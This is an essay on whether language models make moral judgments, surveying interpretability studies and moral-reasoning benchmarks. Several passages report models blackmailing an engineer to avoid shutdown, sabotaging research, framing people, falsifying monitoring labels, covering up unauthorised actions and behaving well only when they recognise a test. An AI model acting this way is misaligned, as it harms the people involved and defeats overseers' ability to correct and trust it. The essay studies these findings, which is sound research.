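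Disapproval would need to have different effects. A person who disapproves of an act tends to avoid it, discourage others from it, and blame people for it. (Whether disapproval also has to involve feeling something is a further question.) Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a state in Claude 3.5 Haiku that produces a small part of this behavior. Researchers gave the model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that respond to harm interacted with a refusal feature, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

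An internal response to someone's bad intentions changed the model's behaviour, and intervening on that response confirmed the causal link. But 48.1% is about what guessing would give, as we would expect if the response blocked the model's access to the answer rather than leading it to withhold the answer from a wrongdoer. A filter on a school computer also responds to forbidden content and blocks it, and we don't think the filter disapproves. To look more like disapproval, the same state would have to make the model criticise an act when a user describes it and avoid that act when working as an agent.

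### Whether conduct follows stated views

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies acted as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent reading company email learns that it is about to be shut down, and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models used the affair for blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues quote an example in which the model called its plan "an ethical gray area" and said it "could be considered blackmail", but decided that its assigned goal of serving American interests came first.

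That wording fits Hare's inverted-commas use of moral words very well, since the model mentions what others might call the act and carries on. It also fits temptation, in which a person judges that something is wrong but does it because they want something else more. Even most internalists accept that this happens, because they require a moral judgment to provide some motivation, not to outweigh every other motive.

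Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the misconduct out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the model's average rate of misconduct across three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
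| A larger set of those explained examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting for moral judgment because practice in advising other people changed what the model did when it had something to gain itself. In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma and the AI only comments on it, as in the diary conversation. The quality of the advice also mattered. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better.

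Training on near-copies of the test produced good behaviour that didn't carry over to separate audits. The model trained on advice did best overall on one of these audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from the test, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such dilemmas.

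These results count against the view that a model's moral talk only reports other people's opinions, because learning to report opinions better shouldn't change conduct in this way. But they don't show that the model's verdicts move it to act. Training may have changed the character the model plays, and a different character would both advise and behave differently. Two other findings support this explanation. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although it didn't ask the model for any verdict. And Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

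Kutasov and colleagues also found that their experimental models tended to blackmail less when their answers to open-ended questions about their values were more in line with the constitution. But these models had received different amounts and mixtures of the same kind of training, which could have improved the answers and the behaviour separately. Changing the internal state behind a verdict in a single model, as in the Othello-GPT experiment, would be a better test.

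Good conduct in tests may also not reflect conduct elsewhere. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misconduct in one evaluation, which made the researchers suspicious, and they found that it had recognised the test. We wouldn't give a person much credit for not reading a diary while its owner was watching. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a model can recognise a test without saying so, which makes the problem worse.

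Lindsey (2026), who works on understanding the insides of models at Anthropic, is less optimistic about such training than the results of Kutasov and colleagues might suggest. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a model may condemn an act in conversation but commit it in a setting its training didn't cover. Anthropic researchers have also published case studies in which leading models from several developers assisted fraud, sabotaged code and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI systems.

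People also fail to act on their moral views in unfamiliar situations, so a mismatch between a model's words and its conduct doesn't prove that it makes no moral judgments. It matters more whether the judgment influences the model at all in those situations, for example by making it hesitate, object or choose a less harmful method. Written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence of this influence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

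Lindsey also mentions that AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Covering something up suggests that a model represents how other people would react to it. An amoralist, who knows what others call wrong but cares only about getting caught, would also hide what they did. But people who feel guilty hide things too, so we can't tell from a cover-up alone whether the model is indifferent to the wrong or failed to resist it.

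## What it takes to have the concept of moral wrongness

Anyone who believes that it was wrong to read someone's diary must have the concept of moral wrongness, and that takes more than using the word "wrong" correctly. A small child could learn to say "That's wrong!" whenever one child hits another. The child would use the word correctly every time, but the phrase may be just a sound the child has learned to make on seeing someone hit. People can also have the concept without the word "wrong", as many people who speak no English do.

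In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) first roughly defines having a concept as being able to use it appropriately and accurately. Some AI systems already seem to meet this definition, even for moral concepts. But Semler thinks we mean something more when we say that a person has a concept, and suggests some harder tests.

### Recombination, convention and new cases

One test comes from Gareth Evans, whose theory of names Grindrod adapted to language models. According to Evans's generality constraint, a thinker who has a concept can combine it freely with their other concepts. Someone who can think that reading the diary was wrong and that selling the car was unwise should also be able to think that selling the car was wrong and that reading the diary was unwise. A child who uses "wrong" only for hitting fails this test if they can't wonder whether lying is wrong.

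Chatbots can easily apply the word "wrong" to new cases, but so can someone who doesn't understand the word. If a stranger tells you that reading the diary was "glorp", you can reply that selling the car was glorp too, without knowing what "glorp" means. Evans's constraint also applies to thoughts rather than sentences, so for a model to satisfy it, the same internal state would presumably have to contribute to its verdicts on diaries, cars and everything else it calls wrong.

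Semler also suggests that anyone with moral concepts must at least be able to tell moral rules from conventional ones. This distinction comes from developmental psychology, particularly the work of Elliot Turiel. As Liga and colleagues summarise it, moral violations differ from conventional ones in how serious people think they are, how generally the rule applies, and whether the rule depends on anyone's authority. A head teacher can drop a rule that pupils must call teachers by their surnames, and then first names are fine, but the head teacher can't make it fine for pupils to hit each other. The diary is a mixed case, because a couple could agree to read each other's diaries, and then neither would betray the other by doing so, but their neighbours couldn't agree to it for them.

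Psychologists have written about such examples for decades, so a model may give the standard answers because it has read them. A better test would use cases that nobody has written about. For example, an app might work out what people are writing in their diaries from the sound of the pen. Someone with the concept of wrongness can see that secretly using it on a partner is wrong for much the same reasons that reading the diary is.

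Researchers can't easily be sure that a case is new to a model trained on trillions of words. They can also check whether a model's verdicts stay the same when only the wording changes, and the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied often failed that check when a story was retold from another point of view. This suggests that the models apply the concept of wrongness poorly, but it doesn't show that they lack the concept. People who judge badly in difficult cases still have the concept, because otherwise we couldn't say they are mistaken about what is wrong.

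### Whether the concept requires moral emotions

A system could pass all these tests without feeling anything. In "Robots and the Limits of Morality", a chapter in *Social Robots*, Raffaele Rodogno argues that feeling is essential. Rodogno, whom Semler quotes, says we can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly only if we "master the normative attribution of certain emotions". Roughly, we have to know when emotions such as guilt and indignation are called for, which he thinks a being without moral emotions can't fully grasp.

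The argument rests on a comparison with the concept of red. A blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches could make most of the inferences about colours that sighted people make. But Rodogno holds that she couldn't grasp the connections between colours and states of mind such as happiness or calm, because those connections depend on what it is like to see the colours. Similarly, a being without moral emotions might learn which acts people condemn and still miss part of what "wrong" means.

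Semler replies that this requirement is too strict, and appeals to another thought experiment. Mary is a scientist who knows everything about the physical world, including how colour vision works, but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but Semler thinks they all assume that she already had the concept of red. This is a good reply to the claim that someone who has never seen red has no concept of it. Even if Mary gains a second concept when she leaves the room, one that depends on how red looks, as some philosophers think, she could already believe that ripe tomatoes are red. A being without moral emotions might likewise lack one way of thinking about wrongness and still be able to believe that an act was wrong.

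Semler adds that the blind person can learn the connections that Rodogno says she can't grasp. Other people can tell her that blue is calming, neuroscience might explain why, and she might work out that people associate red with anger because blood and fire are red. Rodogno could reply that the blind person depends on sighted people for her evidence and wouldn't know what people associate with a shade that nobody had described to her. If we extend "wrong" to new cases partly by noticing how we feel about them, a being without feelings might similarly misjudge new cases. But whether it would is an empirical question, as Semler says, and researchers can investigate it in language models.

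The comparison with red also has a weakness that Semler doesn't mention. We normally find out whether something is red by looking at it, but we find out whether it was wrong to read the diary by asking what the partner had agreed to, why the user looked and what happened afterwards. Someone who feels no indignation can ask these questions too. Rodogno might say that they are questions about whether indignation would be fitting. Even then, someone who feels no indignation may be able to answer them, since a person who has never been jealous can often tell when jealousy would be out of place.

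Semler's last reply uses the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. It screams and pulls its hand away from a hot stove but feels no pain. Since it functions as we do, it also uses the concept of wrongness as we do. Semler concludes that we can't rule out a system that uses the concept correctly without being conscious.

Rodogno could accept that the zombie would use the word perfectly and still deny that it has the concept, since part of the dispute is whether having a concept consists in using it. The example also gives less support than it seems to for the view that language models could have the concept. The zombie has a state that doesn't feel bad but otherwise does everything guilt does in us, making it confess, apologise and avoid repeating the act. A language model may have no such state. So the example may show that having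 the concept doesn't require conscious feeling, but it leaves open whether it requires a state that functions as an emotion. Expressivists will probably say that it does.

Rodogno also holds that we need emotions during our moral development to acquire the concept. Semler suggests that a being could acquire it from examples or explicit definitions instead. A language model's training text describes many people feeling guilty or outraged. If the model acquires the concept from this text, other people's emotions will have played a part in its development.

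### Pain and moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, defends a related requirement, that moral agents must be able to feel. Véliz imagines beings who act just as we do in moral life, giving to charity and betraying their friends, but who feel no pleasure, pain, empathy or guilt. These moral zombies could do a lot of good and harm, but Véliz argues that they could not understand what it means to hurt someone, because that requires knowing from experience what pain is like. Their "values" could only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

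In one example, someone asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the person's reason, because it has never felt pain. Semler would say that the zombie can understand the person well enough with a third-person concept of pain. We use this concept whenever we think about someone else's pain, which we don't feel either. A being that had only this concept could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they act, and that causing pain is bad. Semler argues that this is enough to know what it ought to do.

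The difficult item on Semler's list is that causing pain is bad. Véliz can ask how a being that has never felt pain could know this, except by being told. This is a fair question, but many people's moral knowledge starts with being told. Véliz also accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because having some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. This makes Véliz's requirement more plausible, but it also means that we regularly understand harms we haven't felt by comparing them with ones we have and by listening to people who have felt them. The remaining disagreement is whether this can work for a being with no experience of pain to start from.

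The requirement also fits some wrongs better than others. Suppose the user reads the diary and puts it back, and the partner never finds out. Nobody has suffered, but most people would still say it was wrong. Knowing what pain feels like doesn't help much in understanding why. Knowing what it is like to discover a betrayal might help, but the partner never discovers this one.

Véliz offers psychopaths as evidence. Many are intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but they show no real guilt or remorse, and Véliz concludes that they can't appreciate morality. But psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain. If they lack the concept of wrongness, it must be because they lack moral emotions, so the example supports Rodogno's view better than Véliz's emphasis on pain. It is also controversial whether psychopaths fail to see that their acts are wrong, or see it and don't care. If they see it and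 don't care, they are real-life amoralists, and externalists about motivation would say that they have the concept.

Another argument against moral machines is that robots can't replicate moral judgment because nobody can write morality down as a set of rules for them to follow. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued this in 2015 about autonomous weapons. Véliz makes a similar point with the example of a robot told never to make anyone cry, which would refuse to vaccinate children. Adding an exception for vaccines would fix that case, but the robot would still make mistakes in others.

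This is a strong objection to building a moral machine from a list of instructions, but a weak one to language models, which learn to apply "wrong" mainly from examples. A trained network may still follow a rule in the sense that its weights define a calculation, but a brain might follow one in that sense too. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also suggest that moral judgment may need a "phenomenal quality", meaning that it feels like something to make one. Semler objects that they don't explain why, and that the difficulty about rules has nothing to do with consciousness.

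Semler doesn't conclude that chatbots have moral concepts. Semler's doctoral thesis from the same year, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that existing AI systems have no mental states at all. About these systems, it shows only that they could be moral agents in principle. We have to look inside existing models to find out whether any of them has something like a concept of wrongness.

### An experiment on moral and other judgments

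If a model has a concept of moral wrongness, and not just a general sense of good and bad, we might expect it to treat stealing differently from bad manners. Liga and colleagues tested this on 14 open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

In earlier research, some attention heads influenced whether a model preferred "justified" or "wrong" when completing "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". These heads might be responding to the moral subject matter, to the fact that someone's conduct is being judged by some norm or other, or just to the word "morally", so their influence doesn't show that they are specific to morality.

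To separate these possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, with one phrase better than the other. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed with the intended classification.

| Standard | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
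| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain or after severe drought |

The raters gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and gave the pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence an average of 0.2.

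Liga and colleagues had already used other prompts to find the ten heads in each model that seemed most involved in moral answers. They then measured the influence of these heads on the new pairs as follows:

1. They gave the model a phrase followed by either "is morally" or just "is", and recorded the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "right" and "good", and 14 negative ones, such as "wrong" and "bad". The score is the total for the positive words minus the total for the negative ones. If the positive words add up to 0.1 after "Mocking a crying child", and the negative words to 0.6, the score is −0.5. (The numbers in these steps are invented.)
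2. They ran the worse version again, but replaced the output of one head with what that head produces for the better version. If the score rises to −0.4, the head has an effect of 0.1.
3. They did this for every head in the model and worked out each head's share of the total effect, ignoring plus and minus signs. If the effects add up to 2, this head has a share of 5%.
4. They divided the ten heads' average share on the moral pairs by their average share on the pairs about the four other norms.

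A ratio well above 1 would mean that the ten heads specialise in morality. Across the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

| What the heads might respond to | What we would expect | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subject matter | A larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms | About the same share, or slightly less |
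| Judgment by any norm | The same share for every norm | Close to this |
| The word "morally" | Little influence when the word is absent | Without the word, still four to five times the share of ten random heads |

So the heads that help a model condemn someone for mocking a child contribute just as much when it judges someone for hacking at a hedge. The models' judgments also depend on these heads in both cases. When the prompt included the word "morally", disabling the ten heads removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. It also removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts in 400 scenarios by other researchers, while disabling random heads removed 1% to 3%.

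The heads may not be specific to norms. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, but nobody has done anything to judge. Without the word "morally", the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. They seem to be part of a general mechanism for telling good from bad, especially where people are concerned.

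The researchers also found many features in the models that became active for moral prompts and not for neutral ones, but most of these were responding to the prompt's last word, "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a moral phrase with the same ending, and barely active for a moral phrase without "morally". However, the features that the researchers could extract captured little of the difference between the two versions in a pair, so the researchers may have missed others that respond to moral subject matter.

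### Knowing that a matter is moral

The models could nevertheless distinguish moral matters from others. Liga and colleagues gave them five examples that introduced words for the different standards, then had them complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". A model's most probable word matched the raters' standard 81% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing among the five standards would be right 20% of the time.

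A model might do this just by recognizing topics, since children and theft come up more often in moral phrases than in phrases about hedges. To check, the researchers wrote 23 pairs of phrases that differ in who bears the consequences. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while failing to fasten your own is mainly imprudent. The models assigned the moral words a higher probability for the moral phrase in 84% of comparisons, which is fairly good evidence that they distinguish the standards as well as the topics.

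This information slightly influenced the verdicts. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers found a direction in the internal states that was associated with moral words. Removing it, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference for the morally better version by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models, and had a smaller effect or none on the other pairs.

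The models may have the concept of moral wrongness even if they have only a general concept of badness and a label for moral topics, because combining the two may be all that the concept requires. If an act is morally wrong when it is bad by a moral standard, then a thinker could judge it wrong by combining "bad" with "by a moral standard", just as it could combine "bad" with the standards of etiquette or taste. This is the kind of recombination that Evans had in mind. People may work this way too. Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgment is a separate domain of the mind or one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct, but nobody thinks that we would lack the concept of wrongness if the second view were correct.

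The case is weaker if wrongness is more than badness by a particular standard. We normally treat an act's wrongness as a much stronger reason against it than its rudeness, and we think wrongdoers deserve blame. If a model has this concept, recognising that a matter is moral should make a big difference to what follows, yet removing that information from these models made only a small difference. But the experiment measured only a preference among words. The score also counts "wrong" and "bad" together, so it can't show whether a model calls mocking a child wrong and a badly cut hedge merely bad.

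Another limit is that even the largest of these models is small compared with those behind the leading chatbots. The pattern was much the same in three families of models and from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect it in larger models, but those might develop more specialised machinery. The models also completed short English phrases instead of answering users. When the researchers asked them to choose between two options labelled A and B, only about half of the models were affected more by disabling the ten heads than by disabling any of the random sets. Results of this kind also cannot establish whether a model feels anything, or what makes an internal state a state about morality.

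### Directions for care, fairness and loyalty

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied larger models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used moral foundations theory, according to which human morality involves several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal states over short scenarios about it and subtracted the average for other scenarios, including violations of merely social norms. The result is a direction in the model's internal states that should correspond to that concern.

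They then measured how far a model's states pointed in each direction as it processed Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern. In all seven base models, posts about a concern scored higher on its direction than other posts did. The differences were modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the scores overlapped a lot. But the differences show that a model can learn these distinctions from predicting text, before any training on human feedback. That training then strengthened some of the distinctions and weakened others, depending on the model.

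Adding a direction to a model's internal states also changed its answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, adding the direction more strongly produced a steadily larger shift towards that concern. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have an organised set of moral concepts, rather than just "moral mimicry".

The two studies are compatible, since a model can represent which moral concern is at stake and still use general mechanisms to reach a verdict. But Liga and colleagues' results give reason for caution about the stronger conclusion. A direction that makes a model agree more with statements about care might work by making it favour a topic or a vocabulary. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by including social norms in their comparisons, but their directions also shifted the models' answers about political ideology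 and other values. They see this as a sign that the models have learned how moral concerns correlate with ideology and other values in people, but it could also mean that the directions are not specifically moral.

Neither study varied whether someone in authority permits the act, although this is one of the main ways psychologists separate morality from convention. Researchers could test this by taking pairs like those of Liga and colleagues and adding that the host has told everyone to skip the greetings, or that the playground staff allow people to mock crying children. If a model has the concept of moral wrongness, permission should change its verdict on the party guest much more than its verdict on the person who mocks a child. Removing the information that the second case is a moral matter should then make the staff's permission affect the verdict more.

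## How moral reasoning is told apart from its imitation

Someone who has the concept of wrongness can still reach a verdict without any moral reasoning, for example by repeating what a friend thinks. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, break moral reasoning down into four abilities:

1. identifying the morally relevant facts,
2. turning those facts into considerations for or against an act,
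3. weighing considerations that conflict, and
4. recommending something reasonable that fits the result.

Suppose the user read the diary because they feared that their partner was ill. A person thinking this through would notice the fear and the partner's lack of consent, see that these support opposite verdicts, and decide which matters more. A chatbot can write a paragraph that goes through the same steps, but it is much harder to find out whether anything like them led to its verdict.

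### Understanding why an act is wrong

In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills distinguished knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. Suppose it was wrong for the user to read the diary because the partner had trusted the user not to look. If a trustworthy friend tells the user that it was wrong, the user may come to know this and still have no idea why. Hills listed six abilities that a person who understands why has, at least to some degree.

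| Ability | In the diary case |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | A friend mentions the partner's trust, and you see how that makes the reading wrong |
| Explain it in your own words | You tell the user what they did to their partner, without reciting the friend's sentence |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | You hear only that someone broke a partner's trust by reading a diary, and conclude that it was wrong |
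| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | You hear that someone played a flatmate's voicemail after promising not to, and conclude that this was wrong too |
| Give the reason, given the conclusion | You hear that the reading was wrong, and pick out the broken trust rather than the coffee stain on the cover |
| Give a similar reason for a similar conclusion | You do the same for the voicemail |

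The abilities that involve similar cases best distinguish understanding from memory. Someone who had memorised explanations for a thousand cases could seem to understand them all, yet be unable to explain a new one. Language models have processed far more explanations than that, so a good answer about a diary is weak evidence that a model understands anything about trust.

### Performance and competence

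In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues, who include philosophers and Google DeepMind researchers, distinguish moral performance from moral competence, according to the university news site UAB Reporter (2026). A system performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The facsimile problem, as they call it, is that a good enough copy of moral reasoning looks just like moral reasoning.

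The philosopher Joshua May says that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. This is evidence that the AI performs well, but it doesn't show that the AI is reasoning morally, because people can prefer an argument for its tone or length, and an imitation of moral reasoning could have both.

Haas and colleagues propose adversarial questions, which a model is unlikely to have seen and for which the familiar answer is wrong. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and unusual family relationships. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. The son would then raise his own half-sibling, which sounds like incest, although no relatives have had sex. A system that matches words might condemn the donation as incest. A person might also object to it, but would need a different reason.

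They also want researchers to ask the same question in different words and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the open-ended and multiple-choice versions of a question. They want tests that change details in a story, too. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and telling the lie on a Monday rather than a Tuesday makes no difference.

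Tests need to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. A chatbot that condemned everyone who read a partner's diary would pass any test that changed only the day of the week. If its verdict also changed when the partner had asked the user to read the diary, and changed back when the partner had asked under duress, its answers would be harder to explain without supposing that consent affected them. Failures are harder to interpret, since a model that fails on a reworded question may be reasoning badly rather than imitating.

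May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Hardly anyone has run the tests in full, so they can't yet support a firm conclusion either way.

### Tests that score the verdict or the style

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed earlier tests of moral reasoning and found that most measured whether a model's verdicts matched people's. This is a strange standard for reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that meets it to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions, including their mistakes. Such a system might be very bad at mathematics, even though it had learned a lot about people.

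*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) draws a related distinction between reflecting human values and correctly applying moral principles to particular cases. RIET Lab, the research group behind the paper, tested how well twelve leading models apply principles. The models scored low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the shortfall came from the required output format and the task's framing.

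Scoring a model's arguments rather than its conclusions brings other problems. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, 2026) used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through respect for rules and social order (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6). They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, and had another model assign each answer to a stage. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% of people's. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

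Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that produces it in people. The results fit that description, but they also fit the possibility that the models learned to reason from their training text, which includes a great deal of moral philosophy. Nothing about reasoning requires a reasoner to have developed through childhood. Kasat and colleagues also argue that a system that gives identical outputs to different problems isn't reasoning about them. However, the outputs were alike in their stage of moral reasoning, and two quite different arguments can both appeal to universal principles.

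Their most interesting finding is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage. But choices don't have stages, so this mismatch isn't a failure. Kohlberg was interested in people's reasons because the same choice can rest on very different ones. A person may refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for everyone's rights.

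### Finding what matters in a story

Kilov and colleagues tried to test the first step of moral reasoning, which is working out which details matter. Most test stories leave the model little to work out, because they omit irrelevant details, use words like "steal" and "lie", and end with a question about what someone should do. In one published story that Kilov and colleagues used, a reviewer finds that a product may harm its users and must choose between criticising it publicly and staying on good terms with the company.

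In a first experiment, six models and a group of people without philosophical training answered questions about 12 published stories. They had to identify the morally relevant features, say how important each was and why it mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

The researchers turned the comparisons into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players. If A has score a and B has score b, then

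P(judges prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features and the people who answered scored 0, which means judges would prefer GPT-4o's answer to a person's about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new stories with no morally loaded words and with irrelevant details added. Professional philosophers also answered. The scores below for identifying relevant features have been converted into percentages.

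| Model | Preferred to a person's answer, published stories | Preferred to a person's answer, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at weighing the features in the new stories. No model did significantly worse at giving reasons for the features it had found or at reaching a conclusion. This suggests that the models could argue well enough once they had found features to base an argument on.

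The drop is real but modest, and irrelevant detail may not have caused it. The new stories differed from the old ones in several ways, and the old ones may have been in the models' training data. The people also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. The judges rated the philosophers no higher than the untrained respondents, so either philosophers have no special skill at this or the judges couldn't detect it.

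All six models are now obsolete, and one of the researchers has since changed his mind about what the experiment showed. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Lazar calls the earlier set of stories "just too small". His group generated more than 4,000 new cases, kept 1,000, and asked newer models to list the morally relevant features. They then buried each case in irrelevant detail, put it in the middle of an unrelated chat, or added distractions meant to confuse the models. The models still listed much the same features. The test wasn't trivially easy, because the noise completely disrupted the answers of a very small model with half a billion parameters.

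Comparing a model's list with its earlier one measures consistency, though, and a model could consistently overlook the same thing. Noticing the right features also doesn't guarantee a consistent verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retold stories had a similar effect. Perhaps models can identify what matters, but other things still influence how they weigh it.

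### A thousand cases and 23,018 criteria

*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades moral reasoning itself. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote marking criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act. In one, an AI considers misleading its designers to help more people in crisis. One criterion for this dilemma is that the response considers obligations to the patients who will rely on the system. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not meet this criterion because its reasoning dealt only with the designers.

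Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria as a percentage of the total weight, ignoring signs. Suppose a rubric for the diary had three criteria: mentions the partner's trust (+3), suggests a way to make amends (+2), and encourages further snooping (−3). A response that only mentioned trust would score (3 + 3) / 8, or 75%. The language model GPT-oss-120b graded responses against the criteria, and its grades matched those of human experts about as well as the experts' grades matched each other.

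The models' final answers averaged 72.3%, while the reasoning they wrote before answering averaged 55.0%. They did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at explaining how conflicting considerations bear on each other, where their written reasoning met about 48% of the criteria. Skill at mathematics and programming didn't predict these scores.

The score for written reasoning is lower partly because some companies chose to show only a summary of their models' reasoning, as with Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1% on the summaries and 74.3% on its answers, but this gap is not enough to conclude that its reasoning was half as good as its answers.

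It is also hard to say whether 72.3% is a good score. To check that the criteria could distinguish good essays from bad ones, the researchers had experts write short essays of high, medium and low quality on 30 of the cases. Two sets of high-quality essays, which argued for opposite conclusions, averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. These essays were about 500 words long, and the models' answers were usually longer, which gave them more chances to satisfy a criterion. Still, if experts' best essays earn only about half marks, it isn't clear that the criteria measure what models lack.

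### What the reanalysis changed

Zhu and Lazar used the same dilemmas and criteria to reach a much more favourable result. They made two separate changes.

| | Original scoring | New task | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | An analysis of the case | A list of marking criteria for the case | An analysis of the case (the original responses) |
| What the judge looks for | Whether the analysis meets each expert criterion | Whether the point of each expert criterion appears in the model's list | Whether the analysis meets each expert criterion, after rewording 44% of them |
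| Result | 68% to 72% for three leading models on 100 cases | 84% to 89% for the same models and cases | 89.3% on average for 13 models, up from 70.9% |

They made the first change because the experts had written marking criteria, without having to fit every relevant point into one essay, while the models had written analyses. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote criteria instead, its list captured 89.0% of the experts' points, whereas its analyses had scored 70.9%.

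The second change was to reword criteria that broke the benchmark's own rules by requiring one particular line of argument instead of something most good answers would include. For the diary case, an invented example might be "Honestly acknowledges the breach of trust and explains how it will affect the couple's plans", which could be made more general as "Acknowledges the breach of trust". GPT-5.4 flagged 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria and proposed new wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Every model's score then rose by 17 to 21 points, even though the answers were the same.

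So a good part of the original shortfall came from the marking. But the new scores are weaker evidence of the models' ability than they seem. When asked for a list, Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, captured 81.2% of the experts' points, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same cases, the two Llama models' analyses scored only 53% to 54%. Listing everything that might matter requires no weighing, and anyone who has read enough ethics can do it. The reworded criteria have a similar problem. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, scores 89.0% on them, while Claude Sonnet 4 scores only 84.2%. If such small models do this well, either moral analysis is easy or the test no longer measures the difficult part.

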